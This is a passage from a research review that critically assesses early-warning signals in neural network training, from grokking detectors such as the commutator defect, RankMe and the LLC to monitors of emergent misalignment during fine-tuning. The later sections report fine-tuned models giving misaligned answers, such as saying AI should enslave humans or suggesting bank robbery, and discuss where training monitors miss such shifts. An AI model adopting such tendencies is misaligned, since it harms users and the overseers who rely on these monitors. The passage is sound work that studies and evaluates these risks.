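| Fitted exponent | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.18 |

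The exponent in the last row comes from a power law that Xu fitted on each task:

lead = C × (grokking step)^α

If α is above 1, the lead takes up a larger share of the run when grokking is slower. In modular arithmetic, the share rose from 24% at a learning rate of 0.003 to 95% at 0.00003. Xu considers this the signal's most practical feature, because waiting is most wasteful when training is slow.

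The modular-arithmetic fit leaves out 29 of the 72 grokking runs (four formulas, three random seeds and six learning rates), because Xu fitted only the 43 with a detectable onset. At the two fastest learning rates, grokking took under 1,000 steps and the defect rose at about the same time, so the alarm could hardly have come first. Those rates account for only 24 runs, so at least five of the excluded runs must come from slower training. A run might have been excluded because it had no alarm or because its alarm came no earlier than the jump, so the share of excluded runs can't be read directly as a miss rate.

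### The alarm does not date the jump

The Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001 differ only in their random seed, which makes them a good test of whether an early alarm means early grokking:

| Seed | Alarm | Grokking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | Step 1,000 | Step 44,000 | 43,000 steps |
| 2024 | Step 9,000 | Step 32,000 | 23,000 steps |
| 42 | Step 13,500 | Step 29,000 | 15,500 steps |

The three networks grokked in the reverse order of their alarms. Three runs are too few to show that earlier alarms mean later grokking, but there is no sign here that they mean earlier grokking. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 in all three Dyck runs, which then grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu measured the defect at most once every 100 steps and needed three measurements to set the baseline, so step 200 is about as early as an alarm could come. In Howe's experiments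 on induction heads, by contrast, when the precursor formed predicted almost perfectly which run would come first.

How can the alarm be so uninformative about timing when the power law fits so well? The following explanation is not Xu's. The lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so the grokking step is on both sides of the fit. Suppose the alarm always went off at step 1,000, regardless of what the network was about to do:

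| Grokking step | Lead | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 99% |

The lead grows more than proportionally with the grokking step, so it takes up a larger share of slower runs. If the alarm comes at a fixed step c and the network groks at step T, the lead is T − c. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of the lead against T is T / (T − c), which is always above 1, so a fixed alarm step automatically produces an exponent above 1.

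Replacing the real alarms in Xu's published run tables with alarms at a fixed step for each task produces nearly the same power laws. For the 11 SCAN runs, keeping the real grokking steps but setting every alarm at step 1,000 gives a fitted exponent of 1.21, against 1.18 for the real alarms. The fit accounts for 98.5% of the variation, against 99.0%. For the 15 Dyck runs, setting every alarm at step 600 gives an exponent of 1.12, against Xu's 1.13.

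The real alarms did move somewhat. On SCAN they came between steps 700 and 3,000, about a fourfold range, while the grokking step varied 68-fold. In modular arithmetic, the averages suggest that the alarm moved from about step 1,600 at the main learning rate to about step 8,000 at the slowest, while grokking moved from about step 2,700 to step 136,000. Slower learning rates delayed grokking much more than they delayed the alarm. Xu's results show that the defect rises early, but not that the timing of its rise is connected to the jump.

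The power laws also predict impossible leads within the range of their own data. No alarm can come before training starts, so the lead can't exceed the grokking step. With Xu's constants for SCAN, the predicted lead exceeds that limit in any run that groks after about step 39,000. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, and the formula gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps. The Dyck formula fails in the same way after about step 51,000, and the slowest Dyck run grokked at step 68,000. An exponent above 1 can describe a limited set of runs, but extrapolating it to longer ones, such as the training of a large model, isn't justified.

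On Dyck, the exponent also depends heavily on one run. Xu reports fitting 14 runs, but the table lists 15 with a lead, and refitting all 15 reproduces the published exponent of 1.13. Without the run whose alarm came only 200 steps before grokking, the exponent falls to 0.97, and the claim that the lead grows faster than the grokking step would no longer hold for that task.

Even the length of the lead depends on how Xu dates grokking. On Dyck and SCAN, the main results use the point where accuracy stays at 98% or higher for three evaluations in a row. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu dates six of these runs by the first step with 95% accuracy, and the leads shrink:

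| Runs | Lead to lasting 98% accuracy | Lead to first reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, learning rate 0.001 | 2,700 to 7,300 steps | 400 to 1,200 steps |
| SCAN, learning rate 0.0001 | 5,300 to 6,200 steps | 1,500 to 2,300 steps |

One Dyck run at the fastest learning rate is an extreme case. Accuracy swung back and forth across the 98% line more than 80 times, as it did in every run at that rate. The alarm went off at step 900, just as accuracy first crossed the line, but accuracy didn't stay above it until step 11,900. Xu counts this as a lead of 11,000 steps. For a dangerous ability, the lead would be zero, because a model is dangerous at any checkpoint where it has the ability, even if it later loses it.

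Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, also changes the lead. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small networks on modular addition and multiplication together. With a weight decay of 1.0, the mean lead was 6,533 steps. At 0.5, the alarm did not go off until about step 15,400, so the mean lead was only 800 steps, or 4.9% of the time to grokking. A developer who had measured long leads under one setting could therefore get almost no warning under another.

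At weight decays of 0.3 and below, the leads were even longer, up to about 70% of the time to grokking. But the defect repeatedly spiked to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and fell back, while its rolling median stayed flat until just before grokking. Xu's rule counts the first crossing, so a brief spike can trigger a warning. For practical monitoring, Xu recommends waiting for a sustained rise, which would have come much later in these runs.

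### Does the curvature cause the jump?

A signal is more trustworthy if it is part of the mechanism that produces the ability. Xu reports that, in modular arithmetic, 68–83% of the variation in the weights' path through training lay along a single direction. Xu proposes that the network stays in this narrow channel while it memorises, and that curvature builds up in the directions across the channel before the network escapes, which is when it groks.

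The difference between the two step orders, θ_AB − θ_BA, was almost entirely perpendicular to the channel. Xu reports a score of 1.000, where 1 means fully perpendicular. This is unsurprising, because in a space of 290,000 dimensions a random direction would also score above 0.999 against a channel of a couple of dozen dimensions. The small remaining overlap is more informative. It was 1.8 to 2.9 times what random channels gave, so curvature was somewhat related to the directions of learning.

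The path was a less consistent signal than the defect. Xu reports that it became less concentrated along its main direction before grokking in modular arithmetic and on Dyck, but on SCAN it kept getting more concentrated until after the network had grokked. The Dyck lead is doubtful because concentration peaked at step 600, and although Xu dates grokking in that run to step 2,900, the run first reached 95% accuracy at step 600. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) tracked another measure of the recent path in larger models, of 51 and 124 million parameters. Its timing was also inconsistent, since whether it led or lagged the loss on held-out text depended on how many updates the calculation included.

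Xu also intervened in training. Some interventions suppressed motion across the channel by removing the part of each gradient that pointed across it or by penalising such motion. Others boosted the defect by pushing the weights along the direction in which the two orders differ or by adding noise.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove motion across the channel | Prevented grokking | About 2.3 times slower | About 50% slower |
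| Penalise motion across the channel | Prevented grokking | Prevented grokking within the time allowed | Delayed grokking |
| Push along the commutator direction | No effect | Prevented grokking within the time allowed | About 50% faster |
| Add noise | No effect | About 32% faster | About 40% faster |

Suppression thus delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, but boosting had mixed results. In modular arithmetic, Xu pushed the weights every 50 steps, by up to 500 times the size of a normal gradient step, and all 27 runs still grokked at about the usual time. On SCAN, the run with added noise grokked at about step 8,500, while the comparison runs took 9,500 to 17,500 steps. This speed-up may be ordinary variation, because three untreated runs in Xu's main SCAN experiment, at the same learning rate, had grokked by step 7,200.

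The suppression results are stronger, but they concern the motion of the weights, not the defect. In modular arithmetic, the most severe restriction let the weights move in only 16 of 290,000 directions, and none of 12 runs grokked. Restricting them to 16 random directions prevented grokking just as completely, which is unsurprising because a network can learn very little with so few.

Milder versions of the experiment make a better comparison. When Xu removed 75% of the motion outside the 16 learned directions, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later, compared with a delay of under 50 steps for 16 random directions. Xu takes this as evidence that the learned directions are special. But the random version is a weak control. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so removing 75% of the rest is nearly the same as making the whole gradient four times smaller, and AdamW largely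 cancels a uniform change like that. The experiment shows that tilting the updates towards the directions used for memorising slows grokking, but not that a rise in the defect causes grokking. The failed pushes in modular arithmetic suggest that it doesn't.

### Networks that never grok

For anyone who wants an alarm, the most useful part of the modular-arithmetic paper is the two formulas that no network grokked. The networks trained on these formulas had the same settings as the others and never got past 78% accuracy on unseen equations, yet their defect grew to 30–50 times its early level. This raises the question of whether Xu's alarm would have gone off falsely.

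They clearly passed the first part of the rule, which requires a tenfold rise. The second part requires a defect above 20, and Xu reports how much the defect grew in these runs but not whether it exceeded 20. The largest growth was 47-fold, which would have been enough if the defect started at 0.43 or higher. Xu also writes that early in training, before any network had grokked, the defect followed overlapping paths in runs that later grokked and runs that didn't. If so, a rule that flags grokking runs early will probably also flag some that never grok.

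Networks trained without weight decay provide similar evidence. The four formulas that normally grok mostly fail to do so without it, but Xu found that their defect rose at a comparable rate. In the two-task experiments, Xu found that networks without weight decay never grokked and that their final defects ranged from 0 to 52, so at least one ended well above the floor of 20. Whether it also passed the tenfold test depends on its starting level.

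A threshold of 100 times the baseline would have excluded both of the failed formulas and still caught every run that grokked at the main learning rate, since the defect in those runs eventually grew at least 513-fold. But the two groups separated only later in training, and Xu says that the difference is apparent only in retrospect. A stricter alarm would therefore come later and give less warning. It would also have to work at fast learning rates, where the largest defects in grokking runs were only about 20 to 60.

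Xu reports no false positives among six control runs on Dyck and SCAN, but this figure counts the control runs that grokked rather than those in which the alarm went off. The run tables can't supply the missing count because they list only networks that grokked, omitting one Dyck run and one SCAN run that did not. Counting false positives properly requires runs in which the ability is blocked from forming, and a record of every alarm in them.

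The alarm also missed one of the 12 grokking runs, a SCAN network that grokked at step 2,500. This miss qualifies Xu's conclusion from modular arithmetic that a rise in the defect is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The curvature may still have changed in that run without the rule detecting it.

A better threshold probably could not fully fix the alarm, because the defect does not directly measure weight decay. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the loss, and the defect depends only on the loss at the current weights. Two networks with the same weights at some step would therefore have the same defect, even if one was training with weight decay and about to grok while the other was training without it and would never grok.

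## Do other geometric measures also move first?

Among the geometric measures that researchers have compared, RankMe has the best record of changing before an ability appears. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) compared it with four others in small transformers learning eight simple tasks. In the smallest network, RankMe changed before the ability appeared in most cases, while the local learning coefficient (LLC) never did. The comparison didn't include the commutator defect. Because a researcher has to choose the inputs used to compute RankMe, it can warn only about abilities that someone has already thought to watch for.

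### What RankMe, the LLC and sharpness measure

To compute RankMe, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, such as 200 addition problems, and records the activations. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds perpendicular axes for this cloud of points and gives its extent along each one. Dividing each extent by the sum of them all gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Then

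RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four axes have equal shares, RankMe is 4. If three axes have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum in the brackets is 0.64 and RankMe is about 1.9, because the cloud is stretched mostly along one axis.

The LLC describes the loss surface instead. Around a minimum, some settings of the weights have a loss within a small tolerance ε of the lowest value, and together they fill a volume V(ε). This volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast:

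V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the full formula can include a logarithmic factor that changes more slowly. A low LLC means that the weights have a lot of freedom to move without raising the loss. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, stress that this is different from curvature. Four surfaces with two weights, x and y, show the difference at the minimum:

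| Loss | Sharpness | Low-loss area when ε is 100 times smaller | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 | 100 times smaller | 1 |
| 100x² + 100y² | 200 | 100 times smaller | 1 |
| x² (y has no effect) | 2 | 10 times smaller | ½ |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0 | 10 times smaller | ½ |

Making the valley steeper changes the sharpness but not the LLC. Making one weight irrelevant does the reverse.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so researchers sample. A program starts at a checkpoint and takes a few hundred or a few thousand noisy gradient steps, with an added pull that keeps the weights close to where they began. It averages the loss along the way, and the estimate is

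LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training samples and β sets how strongly the loss steers the sampler. If many directions are flat, the program keeps finding points with low loss and the estimate is low. In theory the LLC exists only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training anyway, as long as the pull was strong enough, but they have no theoretical explanation for this.

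Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a model with a million weights, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, so researchers compute sharpness without writing out the matrix. In the simplest method, they choose a direction, compute how the gradient changes after a small step in that direction, and use that change as the next direction. Repeating this turns the direction towards the greatest curvature, and the size of the change relative to the step gives the eigenvalue. Billa used a more refined version to find the top 20 eigenvalues.

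### Billa's comparison

Billa trained transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, sorting, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Every task had three difficulty levels, which gives 24 combinations in each network and 120 transitions in all. Billa estimates these amount to only about 40 independent cases, because the levels of a task resemble each other, as do networks of similar size.

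Billa dates a transition to the point where accuracy rises above 10% and stays there for at least five checkpoints. By this definition, the networks learned the first four easy tasks (copying, reversing, comparison and parity) within 1,000 steps in all but one case. The four hard tasks mostly took thousands of steps. The smallest network learned two-digit addition at step 6,000 and two-digit multiplication at step 44,500.

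The 10% accuracy threshold is too low for some of the easy tasks. Parity has only two possible answers, so a network that has learned only to write ODD or EVEN would get about half the answers right by guessing. Comparison has the same problem, with three possible answers. The hard tasks are therefore a better test of early warning, and Billa found that raising the threshold to 50% moved their dates by less than 15%.

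| Measure | What it describes | Share of cases in which it led | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Spread of the activations | 86% | 1 second |
| Fisher effective rank | Variety of gradients across single examples | About 62% | 85 seconds |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across batches | About 50% | 15 seconds |
| Sharpness | Greatest curvature of the loss | 17% | 30 seconds |
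| LLC | Degeneracy of the loss surface | 0 of 24 | 11 seconds |

These rates are for the smallest network, though this is less certain for sharpness. RankMe's median lead in that network was about 700 steps, which is short compared with the 44,500 steps multiplication took. The LLC changed at the same checkpoint as the network's performance in 23 of the 24 cases and later in the other one. Billa didn't measure the LLC in the larger networks.

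The 17% figure for sharpness is probably not a fair comparison. Billa's chart shows it as a result for the smallest network, but the appendix describes Hessian measurements only on Pythia, a family of public language models, and links the 17% to them. Billa calls sharpness noisy and lagging, but if the 17% comes from Pythia, it is not evidence about timing in the small networks.

RankMe led less often in larger networks:

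| Parameters | All tasks | Hard tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25 million | 25% | 75% |

Billa gives no rate for the largest network. The last row can't be right if both columns count the same cases. Half of the tasks are hard, so leading on 75% of them would make the overall rate at least 37.5%.

Billa attributes the decline to the easy tasks. In every network, RankMe falls sharply on all tasks during the first 200 steps, as the random initial activations reorganise. The larger networks learn the easy tasks during this fall, which leaves no time for a warning. This is a reasonable argument for concentrating on the hard tasks, but the initial fall looks much the same whether the ability emerges after 200 steps or 40,000. A developer would therefore have to ignore the initial fall and wait for a later change.

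Another limitation is that Billa calculated the rates retrospectively rather than by testing an alarm. For each task, Billa took the changes in RankMe and in performance from one checkpoint to the next, then shifted one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints to find the best match. RankMe counted as leading if its changes came earlier in the best match and the correlation was stronger than 0.3. This calculation uses the whole run, including the transition, so a developer could not do it in time to act. The lead in steps is also imprecise, because the gap between checkpoints grew from 100 steps to 2,000 during training.

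All 120 abilities eventually appeared, so the experiment can't show how often RankMe would change in the same way on a task the network never learns.

### Could RankMe predict which ability comes next?

Billa also tested whether RankMe could predict the order in which a network would learn its tasks. After the initial fall, RankMe reaches a floor that depends on the task. Across the five network sizes, the floor averaged 2.1 for modular arithmetic and 3.9 for addition. Billa checked, for pairs of tasks, how often their floors predicted which one the network would learn first, which guessing would get right half the time.

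| Pair of tasks | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One easy and one hard | 88% |
| Both hard | 78% |
| Both easy | 27% |
| Order reverses between two network sizes | 26% |

The 88% is the highest figure but the least useful, because it means that RankMe can distinguish a task like copying from one like multiplication, which anyone can do by reading the task descriptions. Similarly, a developer doesn't need a geometric measure to expect a model to learn to write a short script before it can break into a well-defended network. Even the 78% depends heavily on multiplication, which is obviously the hardest of the four hard tasks.

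RankMe did worse than guessing when the order of learning wasn't obvious, which is when a prediction would be most valuable. At the highest difficulty, the 405,000-parameter network learned addition at step 12,000 and modular arithmetic at step 16,000. The 1.8-million-parameter network learned them in the reverse order, with modular arithmetic at step 12,000 and addition at step 16,000. The floor for modular arithmetic was almost the same in every network, so it could hardly have revealed this reversal.

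Billa also tried 13 measurements as event signals, including the timing of RankMe's fall and the speed of its recovery. None came first in more than 69% of cases across all network sizes.

### The LLC marked stages afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues found a close connection between the LLC and new abilities, but their data don't show that the LLC leads. They followed two transformers through training. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They smoothed the LLC curve, divided each run into stages at its plateaus, and then looked for changes in the network during each stage. The language model went through five:

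| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Hoogland and colleagues write that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in behaviour, and they measured no lead, although Billa describes their work as showing that the LLC changes first. Howe calls their detection of stages retrospective. The smoothing uses measurements from both sides of a plateau, and a developer watching the curve live could confirm a plateau only after the LLC had begun to move again. The two experiments therefore agree more closely on timing than Billa suggests, since in both the LLC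 changes along with the ability.

The plateau at step 6,500 could be read as a warning of induction heads, which formed mainly after step 8,500. But the same rule also produced the plateau at step 17,000, and no known ability followed that one. In two of its later stages, the other network became worse at handling unusually large inputs. A monitor based on plateaus would have raised an alarm for these changes too.

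The language model did show one early sign, in a different weight-space measure. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the weights of the future induction heads began to align with those of the future previous-token heads, so that the induction heads could read the previous-token heads' output. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this change came before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. However, they knew which pairs of heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

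In the smaller network, measures of curvature based on the Hessian missed three of the four boundaries between stages. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, so a developer could not use whichever measure takes less compute as a substitute for the other.

A better estimate of the LLC might still reveal a lead that Billa missed. Billa's sampler used a pull of 10,000 towards the checkpoint, while Hoogland and colleagues used 100 for their language model. If both numbers are on the same scale, Billa's sampler could move each weight only about a tenth as far. Hoogland and colleagues advise using the weakest pull that still keeps the sampler from moving to a better minimum. Their measurements took about 200 hours on a single high-end chip for the 3-million-parameter model, though they later cut this to about two hours per run by sampling less.

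### Newer detectors for grokking

Several newer detectors also use activations, and most were developed on modular arithmetic. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) groups the activations on unseen examples by their correct answer. The ILDR ratio is the average squared distance between group centres divided by the average squared spread within groups. It rises as the network starts to separate inputs with different answers, and the alarm goes off when it passes 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the networks grokked at about step 5,100. The alarm always came before accuracy reached 95%, by 950 steps on average.

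The lead vanished when Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the equations instead of 30%. Golwala's explanation is that, with more data, the activations reorganise at nearly the same time as accuracy improves. That may be true, but the experiment left almost no room for a lead, because these networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100 and the alarm can't go off until it has a baseline from step 3,000.

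ILDR also requires the correct answers to the unseen examples, and a developer who has those can measure the network's accuracy directly. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was already above 30% in four, so an ordinary accuracy curve might have given much of the same warning.

Golwala didn't count false alarms in runs that would never grok. In the closest experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold when the alarm went off, and two of three networks then failed to grok within 20,000 steps. Golwala had acted on a geometric warning and held back an ability. But a lower learning rate slows training at any time, and Golwala didn't test the same cut at other moments, so timing the cut by the alarm may have made little difference.

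*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of RankMe. It applies the same entropy formula to the squared extents of the cloud of activations and scales the result from 0 to 1. During training on modular addition, this spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 at the time of grokking, which for the network used is a fall from roughly 44 effective dimensions to 19. A rapid drop came before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average, but on a permutation task the paper's detection rule flagged only five of ten runs.

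They also propose that grokking should follow once entropy falls below 0.609. This threshold is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so it can't give early warning in every run. One network grokked while its entropy was still 0.654. Their formula for the time left until grokking uses entropy values from before the threshold is crossed, but its 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either way, for networks that grokked at step 14,360 on average.

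Truong and colleagues tested a simple network without attention that never grokked. Its entropy still fell from 0.76 to 0.15, while its accuracy on unseen examples stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They conclude that entropy collapse is not sufficient for grokking.

A measure in *Less is More* (2025) did better on this test but gave no clear advance warning. It estimates the local dimension of the activations, which is the number of directions in which they vary near each point. On modular addition, the average dropped in networks that grokked. It stayed mostly flat, after an early rise, in networks that trained on too few equations to grok within 60,000 steps. The measure needs only training examples, so it is useful for detecting grokking without a separate test set. But it is much less useful for predicting grokking, because the drop began when accuracy on unseen equations started to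 rise.

A long lead can be misleading. Howe's label-free detector had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but it then raised false alarms on new runs that had no transition. Howe concluded that the detector had largely been responding to deliberate changes in the training method rather than to the coming ability.

### Someone has to choose the task

Billa measured RankMe on inputs from each task, so it could track addition separately from sorting. Sharpness, by contrast, covers the whole network at once. When a network learns many tasks together, its total loss is the sum of the task losses, so its Hessian is the sum of the task Hessians. If 24 tasks contributed equally to the total curvature, doubling the curvature of one would raise the total by only about 4%. Billa therefore argues that a measure has to be as specific as the ability it is meant to detect.

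To watch for skill at exploiting software flaws, a developer using RankMe would first need a set of suitable problems. The developer could also use those problems to test the model directly, giving partial credit for its attempts. RankMe would still save some work, because it needs only the problems and not a way to grade the answers. That could matter for tasks such as planning a laboratory procedure, where grading takes an expert.

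The choice of problems may also determine whether a lead appears at all. Billa tested the small networks on inputs from the same source as their training data. The lead became inconsistent on Pythia, where the test questions came from a different source than the training data.

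## Has any such signal preceded harmful behaviour?

A few signals have changed before a model began to behave badly, but only in short fine-tuning experiments. The alarm with the best error rates usually went off at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour. Nearly all the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data from a narrow domain makes it behave badly in general. None of these experiments tested for early signs of a dangerous ability such as hacking.

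### A harmful tendency is not a dangerous ability

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code caused a wide range of worrying behaviour unrelated to code. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans.

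The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

A model can develop a harmful tendency without gaining a dangerous ability. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The fine-tuning had made the model more inclined to suggest crimes without improving its ability to rob a bank.

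Harmful behaviour and dangerous capabilities may form differently inside the network. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one of them. Nadaf's results support this. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found a few activation directions in it that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. A model that cannot multiply, by contrast, has to build that skill, so a signal that detects a shift towards an existing character may not detect a new ability.

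### Gradient peaks and sudden turns

The gradient norm, or length of the gradient, is the only weight-space measure reported to precede harmful behaviour by a clear margin. The result comes from *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025), which tracked behaviour during fine-tuning with several measures worded in plain English. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), the gradient norm peaked substantially before the behaviour changed. Truong calls the peak an early-warning signal but does not say how many steps earlier it occurred.

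It is unclear what the gradient peak indicates. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites Arnold and Lörch's further finding that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. The gradient peak may therefore mark the much larger change in style. Fine-tuning on harmless text also changes style, so a similar peak could occur even if no misalignment follows.

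Turner and colleagues reported a different signal in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using a very small form of LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, the addition to a table of weights is

ΔW = s × b aᵀ

where s is a fixed scale, the vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, and the vector b is the direction in which it pushes the activations. According to Truong, Turner and colleagues found that the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps, and that the transition was visible in both the weights and the behaviour. This description suggests a simultaneous signal rather than a leading one.

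Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the test on a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice. If v is one of the two vectors and t the training step, they measured

turn at step t = cosine of the angle between (v at t − 5) − (v at t) and (v at t + 5) − (v at t)

A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. The calculation needs the vector from five steps later, so a developer could not see a turn until five steps after it happened.

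Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. The gradient norm's only clear peak was also near step 200, and they considered it spurious. The norm did jump whenever they switched the training data between bad and good advice, so a developer could set off an alarm based on the norm just by changing the data.

This is fairly weak evidence against Turner and colleagues, though. Rao and colleagues appear to have compared the turn in the smallest LoRA with misalignment scores from a larger one. Also, when they switched the model to good advice, its misalignment dropped within about five steps without a matching spike in the turn measure, but that measure spans ten steps and could easily miss a change that fast.

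### Progress on the training task

An ordinary learning curve may give some warning of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. They compared every model with a copy trained on secure code. Only seven of the 24 runs became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies. In those seven, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

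A developer could therefore stop early and keep most of the training. However, progress on the task would be a poor alarm. An alarm that went off when a model had learned 90% of the task would come in time in five of the seven misaligned runs and too late in the other two. If the remaining 17 runs also learned the task, it would be a false alarm in all of them. Timing also varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B was last safe at step 24 of 40 in one run and at step 12 in the other.

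The training loss also can't show whether a model is training on good or bad data, because it falls in both cases. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss on the bad data fell. A developer who already knows the data is bad can therefore use the loss to estimate roughly how much harm to expect.

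### Trait-space monitoring

The most thoroughly tested alarm for emergent misalignment uses activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they gave the untouched model instructions to show it and instructions to do the opposite, and recorded its activations on the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction d. At each later checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and computed

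drift = (average activation now − average activation before fine-tuning) · d

Each of the seven directions gives one drift number. A statistical model fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs uses these numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm goes off if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted the alarm on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 checkpoints in the test.

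| What the alarm used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the weight change, one number | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. With seven random directions, the alarm missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%. In another test, the training prompts were the same and only the answers differed, with reckless stories about extreme sports in some runs and careful ones in others. The alarm missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, even though harmless training sometimes moved the activations over 70% as far as harmful training did.

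These error rates measure how well the alarm detects misaligned checkpoints, but not whether it gives advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the median lead was zero and the average was 0.4 steps. All five flags on safe checkpoints came in runs that later became dangerous, so they count as early warnings rather than false alarms. But Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm is mainly a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test.

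It also transferred unevenly to new conditions:

| Change from the original setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters, alarm fitted on the smaller models | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters, alarm fitted on the smaller models | 100% |
| The same Qwen model, alarm fitted on its own runs | 16.4% |
| Training all the weights instead of a LoRA addition | 21.7% |
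| Starting from a model that was already misaligned | 100% |

The Qwen rows show why a developer would need to refit the alarm for each new model. That requires fine-tuning runs in which the model becomes misaligned. When Nghiem and colleagues left almost all such examples out of the fitting data for three of the four models, the alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint in those three. A developer would have no examples of a harm that has never appeared before.

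Trait-space monitoring is a representation measure aimed at one known kind of harm, not a general weight-space alarm. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a related weight-space method by Fierro and Roger, which compares the change in a model's weights with a known direction for misalignment. It can detect misalignment during training without testing behaviour, but the evidence so far comes only from models with 7 billion parameters, and someone must already have found the direction.

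### Signals that rose before tests found anything

Wang and colleagues found an internal signal where behavioural tests detected nothing. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, and identified a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models.

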